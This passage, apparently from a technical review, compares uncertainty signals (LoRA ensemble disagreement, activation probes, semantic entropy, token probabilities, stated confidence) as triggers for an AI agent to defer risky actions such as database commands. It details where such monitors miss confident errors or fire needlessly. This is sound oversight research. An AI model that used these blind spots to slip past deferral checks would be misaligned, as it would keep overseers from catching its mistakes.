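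A smaller spread can be just as good a score, because the builder can lower the threshold to match. The trigger gets worse only if the ranking of inputs changes, for example because errors inherited from the checkpoint no longer produce disagreement while noise from fine-tuning still does. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues didn't test whether the spread of LoRA pairs predicts error. The weak correlations Gleave and Irving found suggest that the ranking may suffer, but they fine-tuned whole models, which were much smaller than those in use today.

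### Forcing the members apart

One response is to reward the members for being different. In Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, the reward applies to the adapters' weights. The method stacks the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and encourages a high value of

nuclear norm / Frobenius norm.

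The nuclear norm is larger when the rows point in many independent directions, and the Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the entries. Suppose two members each have a single row. If both rows are (1, 0), the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm is 1. If one is (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the ratio is √2, or about 1.41.

The gains in accuracy were small. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, a single fully fine-tuned reward model based on Llama 2 7B was right 68.5% of the time. An ordinary ensemble of five LoRA members reached 71.0%, and the diversified version reached 72.0%. On summaries, using a base model of about 350 million parameters, both ensembles scored 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for the single model.

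Diversifying the ensemble had a clearer benefit for the disagreement score. Zhai and colleagues trained a language model to maximize the ensemble's ratings and tracked disagreement as the model's output drifted from the original model's. With the ordinary LoRA ensemble, disagreement rose steeply early on, which made it hard to tell good output from later output that exploited the ratings. With the diversified ensemble, it rose gradually, so a threshold had a better chance of separating the two.

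Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried rewarding differences in the predictions themselves. They split a 2.8-million-parameter model at the 62.5% point and trained the second copy both to predict text and to disagree with the first. The table gives the results in bits per byte.

| Pair | Average loss of the members | Spread | Loss of the pooled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late split, no reward for disagreement | 1.542 | 0.007 | 1.535 |
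| Late split, with the reward | 1.554 | 0.020 | 1.534 |
| Separate training from the start | 1.542 | 0.030 | 1.512 |

The reward nearly tripled the spread, but mainly by making the members worse, so the pooled prediction barely improved. The separately trained pair had even more spread with no increase in average loss. In models of up to 51 million parameters, the reward raised spread by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the members' higher average loss offset 93% to 106% of that increase. This kind of disagreement is a doubtful basis for deferral because it can appear where the original model was right.

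Gentler changes may also help, though the evidence is mixed. *POETS* (2026), which builds ensembles from LoRA adapters on the last layer, reports more diversity when the rank rises from 16 to 256 and when each member trains on differently weighted data, but Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from bootstrapping. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' largest model, raising the rank from 8 to half the network's width increased the remaining spread from 10% to 18%, but in their smallest LoRA test the spread fell from 11% to 9%.

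### Results that favour cheap ensembles

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ensemble of five LoRA adapters for LLaMA-13B on each of six sets of multiple-choice questions. The ensembles were usually more accurate and better calibrated than their individual members. The next table compares the LoRA ensembles with last-layer ensembles. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

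| Questions | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, last layer | Calibration error, LoRA | Calibration error, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 83% | 52% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA | 85% | 48% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| ARC-Easy | 86% | 72% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | 69% | 48% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| MMLU social sciences | 60% | 46% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| MMLU science and engineering | 41% | 32% | 0.40 | 0.25 |

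The last-layer ensembles were much less accurate, probably because a new output layer alone could not adapt the model to the task. The LoRA ensembles were badly overconfident on the hardest questions. The average gap between their confidence and accuracy was 40 points, so the cost rule would let many wrong answers through. Very strong weight decay, which keeps the B matrices small, improved calibration but often reduced accuracy.

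These results are about the confidence of the pooled prediction and don't show that disagreement between ensemble members reveals errors. When models were fine-tuned on one part of MMLU, their pooled confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing questions in that part from questions in other parts. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because the models could answer those other questions too. If so, we can infer little from this result about whether the ensemble could detect its own mistakes.

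*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer et al., 2024) makes a stronger case, mainly with image classifiers. It compares an ensemble of 16 LoRA members with one of 16 fully fine-tuned models. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the LoRA ensemble was 82.5% accurate with a calibration error of 0.035, compared with 79.8% and 0.100 for the fully fine-tuned ensemble. The LoRA ensemble also needed about one-ninth of the memory. On images of skin lesions, the LoRA members gave different labels more often than the fully fine-tuned members did, and their weights had moved in nearly perpendicular directions.

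These results conflict with the branching results partly because the baselines differ. Mühlematter and colleagues show that a LoRA ensemble can beat an explicit ensemble that also takes little compute to build. All members of that explicit ensemble started from the same pretrained model, so both ensembles lacked the diversity that separate pretraining provides. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who point out this difference, compared LoRA with an ensemble that takes far more compute and found that LoRA had much less spread.

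Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared LoRA pairs with fully updated pairs from the same checkpoint and found less diversity with LoRA, whereas Mühlematter and colleagues found more, so the baseline can't fully explain the disagreement. The image classifiers had to learn a new set of labels, which adapters may be able to do in many ways, while the language models only continued to predict familiar text. The two teams also measured diversity differently, and neither study shows which difference is responsible.

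Some of the calibration gains came from LoRA and not from combining members. On CIFAR-100, a single LoRA network had a calibration error of 0.014, lower than that of either ensemble. But on the skin lesion data, combining 16 members reduced the error from 0.085 to 0.037.

Large disagreement can also be misleading, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between scores. If one member scores two answers 3 and 1 and another scores them 13 and 11, both give the first answer an 88% chance of being preferred, although their raw scores are 10 points apart. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), ten reward models trained in the same way from Gemma-2B-IT gave widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may come from shifts of this kind, so the result may not contradict the claim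 that members built on one checkpoint agree. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided such shifts by adding a training term that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

### What to check before trusting a cheap ensemble

The largest of these ensembles used a model with 13 billion parameters, so builders working at frontier scale have to test their own. The most useful test data is a log of actions that went wrong. The builder can run every member on these actions and count how often all of them confidently approve the mistake. If all five members of an ensemble do so on 60 of 100 failures, a disagreement trigger can catch at most about 40, whatever the threshold.

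Disagreement must also predict failures better than a single member's confidence, which takes one forward pass instead of five. The builder can compute the AUROC of both scores on the same failures and successes. For members that output rewards, the comparison should use the probability of preferring one action to another, because raw scores can differ even when members have the same preferences. If the members are clearly less accurate than one carefully fine-tuned model, some of their disagreement probably comes from poor training.

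Training a second ensemble with new seeds and a new data order shows how stable the score is. Wang and colleagues found that data order contributed more to their ensembles' performance than the adapters' random initialization did, so varying only the initialization may give too little diversity. A threshold chosen for one ensemble may not suit another with a different adapter rank or fine-tuning dataset.

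None of these checks shows which of the remaining errors come from the shared checkpoint. To find out, the builder needs at least one model of similar ability from a different pretraining run, perhaps from another developer. This model doesn't have to run in deployment, because it can review a few hundred logged actions, including failures that the ensemble approved. If it flags many of those failures but few of the successes, a separately pretrained model would catch errors that the ensemble can't.

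## Reading uncertainty from a model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. It requires running only one model, while an ensemble requires several. Novelty detectors also use activations, but they measure how unusual an input is. A probe learns from past mistakes, so it could in principle flag a command that looks familiar but is wrong. The main weakness of probes is that they often fail on tasks they weren't trained on.

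### Building a probe

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, follow a typical recipe.

1. Collect questions with known answers and have the model answer each one.
2. Record the hidden state, which is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text. A common choice is the last layer at the token that ends the answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this list has 3,584 numbers.
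3. Label each answer right or wrong. Azizian and colleagues used another language model as the judge.
4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state.
5. Test the classifier on new questions, ideally from a different task.

The classifier is a logistic regression:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, θ is a list with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is −0.5. A hidden state of (1, 0.5) gives a score of 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which the formula converts to 73%. A hidden state of (0.2, 1) gives −1.1, or 25%. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average of

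log(1 + e^(−y(θ·h + b))),

where y is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For the score of 1, this loss is 0.31 if the answer was right and 1.31 if it was wrong. Training also penalises large weights, because 3,584 of them can fit a small dataset by chance.

Like a novelty detector, a trained probe takes little compute to run and can score a request before the model writes anything. It can also score a proposed command before the command runs.

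### What the probe learns to predict

The meaning of a probe's score depends on the labels used to train it. Researchers have trained probes to predict whether an answer is correct, whether the model would give varied answers if asked repeatedly, and whether a stronger model would know the answer. The table shows how these targets can differ.

| The model's situation | Is its answer correct? | Do its answers vary? | Is a stronger model confident? |
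|---|---|---|---|
| It has learned the fact | Yes | No | Yes |
| It lacks the fact and guesses | Usually not | Yes | Often |
| It has learned a falsehood | No | No | Often |
| Nobody can know, as with a coin toss | By chance | Yes | No |

A probe trained to predict whether a model's answers vary misses falsehoods that the model has learned and repeats consistently. It also flags questions whose answers depend on chance, such as the result of a coin toss, where deferring to a mentor doesn't help. A probe trained to predict correctness should catch the learned falsehoods, but it doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from chance. The stronger model's confidence does distinguish them, so it is the training target closest to epistemic uncertainty.

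Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used correctness as the target. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions from Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training target for that question was 67%. They fine-tuned the whole model along with a new output for the prediction, rather than training a probe on frozen activations. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The predictions also responded to context. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. With a Wikipedia article about the hall in the prompt, the prediction rose to 78%. A deference trigger needs this property, because an agent has less reason to defer once it has read the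 relevant information.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups, known as semantic entropy. Each probe learned to predict from a single hidden state whether this entropy was high or low. This training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Across models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the probes usually predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Some of this success may be superficial. One set of biology questions included many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for variation, so a probe could do well just by recognising them. On tasks like those in their training data, the semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as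 well as probes trained on correctness.

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a larger model's confidence to label a smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric. They ran LLaMA 7B on Wikipedia articles written after its training ended and selected positions where its entropy for the next token was between 2 and 3 bits. They then ran LLaMA 65B on the same text. They classed the smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic where the larger model was almost certain, and as roughly aleatoric where the larger model was about as unsure. For example, only one country correctly completes "Vänern is the largest lake in", while many continuations fit "Vänern is".

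A linear probe on the 7B model's activations separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the model's own entropy. Without retraining, the same probe scored 0.79 on code, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer forums. These figures overstate the probe's performance because the researchers left out positions where the larger model's uncertainty was intermediate. Including those positions lowered accuracy on Wikipedia from about 85% to about 75%.

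This target suits systems like ReDAct, where the mentor is a larger model, because handing over a step helps little if the mentor would be equally uncertain. But a confident mentor may still be wrong, and uncertainty caused by gaps in the larger model's knowledge is counted as aleatoric. A developer of the strongest model available also has no stronger model to supply the labels. Ahdritz and colleagues tried a method that needs no larger model in training or at run time. They put a candidate answer into the context as a hint and measured how readily the model copied it, reasoning that a model copies more when it lacks a fact. The AUROC was about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B, 0.61 for LLaMA 30B and close to chance for the Pythia models.

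### What activations add to simpler scores

A probe is worth building only if it beats the probability the model assigns to its answer. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, compared the two on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They also tried a more elaborate Bayesian method that uses linear regression to predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's. It has one set of regressions for right answers and another for wrong ones, and checks which set fits a new answer better. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers. The Bayesian scores also use the output probability.

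| Model | Output probability | Raw hidden states | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 |

Reading the activations helped greatly with Qwen3, whose output probabilities were a poor measure of uncertainty, and only slightly with the other models. The Bayesian method improved very little on a probe of the raw hidden states. The gains from reading activations were more consistent when the models wrote out answers to trivia questions. On these questions, a simpler probe had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy computed from repeated samples.

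A probe with a good AUROC may have learned only which questions are hard, rather than found a sign of the model's own ignorance. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, using six models of 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. They trained a probe on frozen activations and compared it with LoRA fine-tuning, which also adjusts the activations, using about 20,000 graded answers for each. The probe beat simpler scores on multiple-choice questions, but good results on written answers required fine-tuning.

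Kapoor and colleagues then replaced every answer in the training data with an incorrect one and kept the original labels, so that only the question could help predict the label. A model fine-tuned on this scrambled data did about as well as the frozen probe, and so did a classifier that used general-purpose sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning) without access to the model's activations. The frozen probe may therefore have relied largely on how difficult the question was. Models fine-tuned on the real answers did much better, so they had also learned to judge the answers. This skill extended to other models' answers, and Mistral 7B was better at spotting LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes than LLaMA-2 7B was.

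Kadavath and colleagues found that models were slightly more confident on questions that they could answer and another model couldn't. They tested two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data on trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Model A gave itself a 46% chance of answering correctly on the questions that only it got right, and 41% on those that only model B got right. Model B gave itself 48% on its own group and 41% on model A's. If the scores had reflected only difficulty, the two models should have given similar scores to each group.

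Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence that activations can reflect knowledge in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In the 2-billion-parameter model, for example, the feature for known names was active on LeBron James and the one for unknown names on Wilson Brown, an invented player.

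These features also influence what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues raised the "unknown" feature, the chat version of the model refused almost every question about unknown names and one about a famous player. When they raised the "known" feature, it made up facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A feature like this could be used to detect when an agent is about to use a private tool it has never encountered. It probably would have been little help in the July 2026 accident, because Prisma is a well-known name, and a model can recognise the name without knowing what each command does to a shadow database.

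### Transfer to new tasks

An agent's tasks keep changing, so a probe has to work on tasks that weren't in its training data. Kadavath and colleagues measured how much performance drops on such tasks. The table gives AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

| Test task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
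|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to the other tasks. The more varied training also helped on the word problems, which neither version had trained on. Transfer also improved with model size. Calibration transferred less well than ranking. After training on trivia alone, the model gave uniformly low scores on the last-word task, so with a fixed threshold it would have deferred to the mentor on nearly everything.

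Kapoor and colleagues found the same split between ranking and calibration when they applied their fine-tuned models to 62 easy programming problems. The models' training data contained no code. For Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.66 when they asked the model whether its answer was true. For LLaMA-2 7B, it was 0.80, but that model solved only two of the problems, so the figure means little. Calibration improved for Mistral 7B and got slightly worse for the other two models.

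Azizian and colleagues ran the most thorough test of transfer. They trained linear probes on seven datasets and tested each probe on all seven: two of general questions, two of questions with a supporting passage, one of biology questions and two of mathematical problems. Probes trained on factual recall worked on one another's datasets, but those trained on biology or mathematics mostly worked only on their own subject. These main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the patterns were similar for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

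To find out why, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs of probes scored below 0.5, while the pair that transferred best scored above 0.7. When the researchers forced the probes to use as few activations as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of those activations.

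The title overstates this result. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so some of the probes had more in common than chance would produce. Similarity explained only 35% of the variation in how much performance dropped on a new dataset. However, the practical finding doesn't depend on the geometry, because the drops were large.

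More varied training data didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. The best weighted combination of six separate probes also fell short, even though the weights were chosen using labelled examples from the seventh dataset. A larger design, with 16 small networks and a component that chose among them, was no better than a single linear probe trained on the same six datasets. This appears to conflict with the gains Kadavath and colleagues got from varied training, but they fine-tuned a model several times larger. Fine-tuning can change a model's activations to suit the prediction, whereas a probe on a frozen model has to use the activations as they are.

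Earlier studies collected by Azizian and colleagues had results that were just as mixed. Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes trained on true and false statements about several subjects also worked on a new subject. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment and found that accuracy fell by roughly 20% when the statements contained negations. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, a 2025 paper, reports that probes transfer between similar datasets but fail when the type of reasoning changes.

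Training probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness may help them work on new tasks. When Kossen and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on tasks left out of training, the semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers better, with an average AUROC gain of 0.02 to 0.11 depending on the model and the length of the answers. They suggest that variation in a model's answers is easier to read from its activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. On new tasks, however, the semantic entropy probes still did worse than methods that generate ten extra answers.

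When a probe transfers poorly, a cautious threshold can limit how many wrong answers it accepts, but produces many more false alarms. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep the share of wrong answers accepted as correct below 30% on a new dataset. They compared the default threshold with two versions of conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from labelled examples. The table restates their results for a deferral trigger that fires on every answer the probe doesn't accept as correct.

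| Threshold | Errors missed, average | Errors missed, 80th percentile | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 48% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 44% |
| Conformal for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 76% |

The safest version missed few errors but also sent three-quarters of the correct answers to the mentor. A better threshold can't fix a probe that ranks answers badly. Builders therefore need graded examples from the work their agent does, and they should keep whole types of task out of the training data and test the probe on those. A random split of the same logs would put similar tasks in both the training and test sets, making the probe appear to transfer better than it does.

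### Too few errors to learn from

Collecting those examples gets harder as the model improves. Kapoor and colleagues found that about 1,000 graded answers were nearly as useful as 20,000, but they used small models that made many mistakes. If a model gets 98% of its training questions right, 1,000 questions contain only 20 errors. A linear probe with 3,584 weights can nearly always separate those 20 from the other 980, whatever caused the errors, so a perfect fit to the training data doesn't show that the probe has found a useful pattern. At that rate, getting 500 errors would take 25,000 questions.

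Harder questions would supply more errors, but they are expensive and don't stay hard. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) puts the cost of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at around $120,000. It also notes that the best accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to remain difficult, rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year.

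Hager and colleagues propose deliberately impairing a copy of the model so that it gets some easy questions wrong, training a probe on the copy's hidden states, and then using the probe on the original model. They impaired copies using either dropout or unlearning. Dropout switches off random units, in this case in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. Unlearning reverses the usual training step, so that the copy gets worse at predicting the right answers to selected questions. They chose the level of impairment at which the probe's scores on easy questions varied most, a choice that requires no hard questions.

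To simulate a strong model, they used three small models and about 1,000 questions that each model answered with more than 90% accuracy. The probes read the hidden state after the answer. The table shows how probes trained with and without dropout performed on two hard tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

| Test and model | Accuracy | AUROC, ordinary probe | AUROC, dropout | Calibration error, ordinary probe | Calibration error, dropout |
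|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.455 | 0.100 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B | 53% | 0.732 | 0.694 | 0.406 | 0.274 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 14B | 68% | 0.683 | 0.655 | 0.261 | 0.086 |
| GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 0.685 | 0.624 | 0.551 | 0.179 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 12B | 32% | 0.486 | 0.529 | 0.610 | 0.533 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0.591 | 0.574 | 0.399 | 0.237 |
| ARC-Easy, Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 0.824 | 0.791 | 0.054 | 0.199 |
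| ARC-Easy, Gemma 3 12B | 97% | 0.771 | 0.762 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| ARC-Easy, Phi-4 14B | 98% | 0.838 | 0.878 | 0.008 | 0.181 |

On hard questions, the ordinary probes' confidence was far from the models' true accuracy. Dropout reduced this error in all six hard cases in the table, but improved the ranking of correct answers above wrong ones in only one. Unlearning also helped mainly with calibration, making the probes less confident on hard tests as a whole but no better at picking out the wrong answers.

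On GPQA, the best probe for each of the three models did worse than a constant forecast, which gives every answer the same chance of being right, equal to the model's actual accuracy. Hager and colleagues' main measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Llama's best probe scored 0.227, while a constant forecast of 24.7%, the model's accuracy, would score 0.247 × 0.753 = 0.186. This forecast isn't available in practice, because nobody knows the accuracy in advance, but the comparison shows how little the probes contributed, since a constant forecast doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

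Better calibration on hard questions can also make a probe too cautious on easy ones. Phi-4 got 98% of the ARC-Easy questions right, so a calibration error of 0.181 must come almost entirely from scores that were too low. An agent that defers whenever the chance of error is above 2% would needlessly ask about a large share of these questions. Unlearning harmed Phi-4's calibration less on this test (an error of 0.014), but it takes more computation than dropout.

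Another experiment supports keeping epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty apart, because signs of ambiguity in a question were a poor substitute for signs that the model lacked an answer. Hager and colleagues trained probes to recognise ambiguous questions. This improved the Brier score in 8 of 12 cases, compared with 11 when they impaired the model with dropout, and often made the ranking much worse.

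### Who can use a probe

Using a probe requires access to the model's hidden states. The developer of a closed model has this access, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Customers can't use probes on a closed model through an API that returns only text, or text with some token probabilities.

Developers of frontier models have access to the activations but little published evidence to guide them. Kossen and colleagues tested frozen probes on models of up to 70 billion parameters. The detailed work on transfer used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the work on the shortage of errors used models of up to 14 billion. All of these studies scored answers to questions or predictions of text, not an agent's commands. Applying their results to a frontier-scale agent therefore means extrapolating to both a larger model and a different task.

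Customers of a closed model cannot read its activations, but they can grade about 1,000 of its past actions and fine-tune an open model to predict which ones were wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest. The open model then judges each proposed action from its text alone. Using Mistral 7B to judge LLaMA-2 7B's answers worked, so the method can work between models of similar size. A small model may do worse at judging a much stronger agent, because it has to recognise mistakes in work that it could not do itself.

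## Using token probabilities, repeated samples and stated confidence

A customer who can't read a closed model's activations can still score its answers by the probability the model gave to its own words, the agreement among several answers to the same question, or the confidence the model expresses in an answer. None of these signals isolates epistemic uncertainty, and the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant often makes them less reliable.

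### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) sets out, is the product

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × …

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of about 0.68, the product of the three. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Averaging the negative logarithm of each answer's probability over many sampled answers gives an estimate of entropy.

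A low probability for an answer can reflect epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty, or just the number of ways to phrase the answer. If a model splits its probability evenly between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", each gets about 33%, even though all three name the same city.

A high probability can mislead too, especially when a model writes out its reasoning first. If that reasoning ends in a decision to delete a table, the model may give the delete command a probability near 1, even if the reasoning was weak.

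### Agreement among repeated samples

Semantic entropy, which some of the probes in the previous section learned to predict, ignores differences in phrasing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used another model to group ten sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other.

| Meaning of the answer | Samples | Share | −share × log₂(share) |
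|---|---|---|---|
| It empties the database | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| It leaves the database unchanged | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| It asks for confirmation first | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 1.295 bits. If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy of the exact wording would be log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, whatever the answers meant.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and question set, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. Its performance barely changed with model size, but applying it to frontier-scale models is still an extrapolation.

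Now suppose the model has wrongly learned that Prisma leaves the database unchanged, and gives that answer ten times. The semantic entropy is zero, so the trigger doesn't fire. The uncertainty is epistemic, but the samples don't show it. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method targets only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed.

The opposite failure occurs when a question has many good answers. Asked ten times to name a new column in a table, the model might suggest ten different names, all of them fine. The semantic entropy is then 3.32 bits, the highest possible with ten samples, and the agent interrupts someone unnecessarily. Grouping answers by meaning can also be too strict. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others, and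 the method treated these as different meanings.

Confident errors may be especially common after a first mistake. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers by Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on those that began a run of false claims. A system that defers when entropy exceeds a fixed threshold would therefore catch fewer of the later errors.

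Ten samples are also too few to detect small risks. If a model proposes a harmful command 2% of the time, all ten samples will be harmless 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). It would take about 150 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the harmful command at least once.

### Asking the model whether it is right

The third signal comes in two forms. In P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, the builder shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". For stated confidence, the builder asks the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and reads the number from its reply.

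Both predict whether an answer is correct, so in principle they can handle the two cases where semantic entropy fails. A model could give a low score to an answer it repeats every time, or a high score to each of ten good column names. But whatever led the model to a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer on review. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, P(True) had an average AUROC of only 0.698, although it seemed to improve with model size.

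Like probes trained on correctness, these forecasts don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance of being within a given number of years. A model that accurately states 10% has no reason to defer, because a mentor with the same information could do no better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model should state low confidence there too, but anybody who had walked past could answer.

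### What post-training does to calibration

Language models are often well calibrated after pretraining, before anyone trains them to be assistants. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that this holds for the meanings of answers as well as for single tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. When pretrained models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters answered directly, this confidence nearly always matched their accuracy. More capable models were no better calibrated than less capable ones.

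Their explanation is that pretraining penalises miscalibration. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 log₂ 0.7 − 0.4 log₂ 0.3 = 1.00 bits. Lowering the probability to 60% would cut the loss to 0.97 bits, so training tends to make that correction if it is easy to learn. The correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up at each answer.

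Nakkiran and colleagues observed two failures that this account predicts. Training that rewards preferred answers no longer penalises miscalibration in this way, and models trained like this were often overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also made models miscalibrated in mathematics, because a model can't predict its answer before working it out. Pretrained models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples disagreed with it, so a trigger based on that disagreement would make the model ask needless questions.

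OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's calibration got worse after post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured this effect in newer open-weight models, using the probabilities the models gave to the options in MMLU questions. The table gives calibration errors for the largest model tested in each family.

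| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained | Post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The smaller model in each family ended up worse, with an error of 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. P(True) and stated confidence also generally got worse after post-training.

Part of the problem is that post-trained models favour answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message. Stated confidence was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and P(True) was 16 points higher. A builder could therefore present a model's proposed command as somebody else's before asking the model about it. Presenting answers as the user's improved calibration in the experiment, but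 three-quarters of the answers shown were wrong, so any general drop in confidence would have helped. The change might not make confidence scores better at ranking good commands above bad ones.

### Stated confidence in current models

Developers of closed models rarely release pretrained versions, so recent measurements of those models mostly concern stated confidence. Across 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. When they had to predict an age at death to within one year, their stated confidence averaged 34%, but the true chance of being right was under 10%. A trigger based on stated confidence would therefore defer too rarely on hard tasks, where mistakes are most common.

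ConfidenceBench tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, who scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation.

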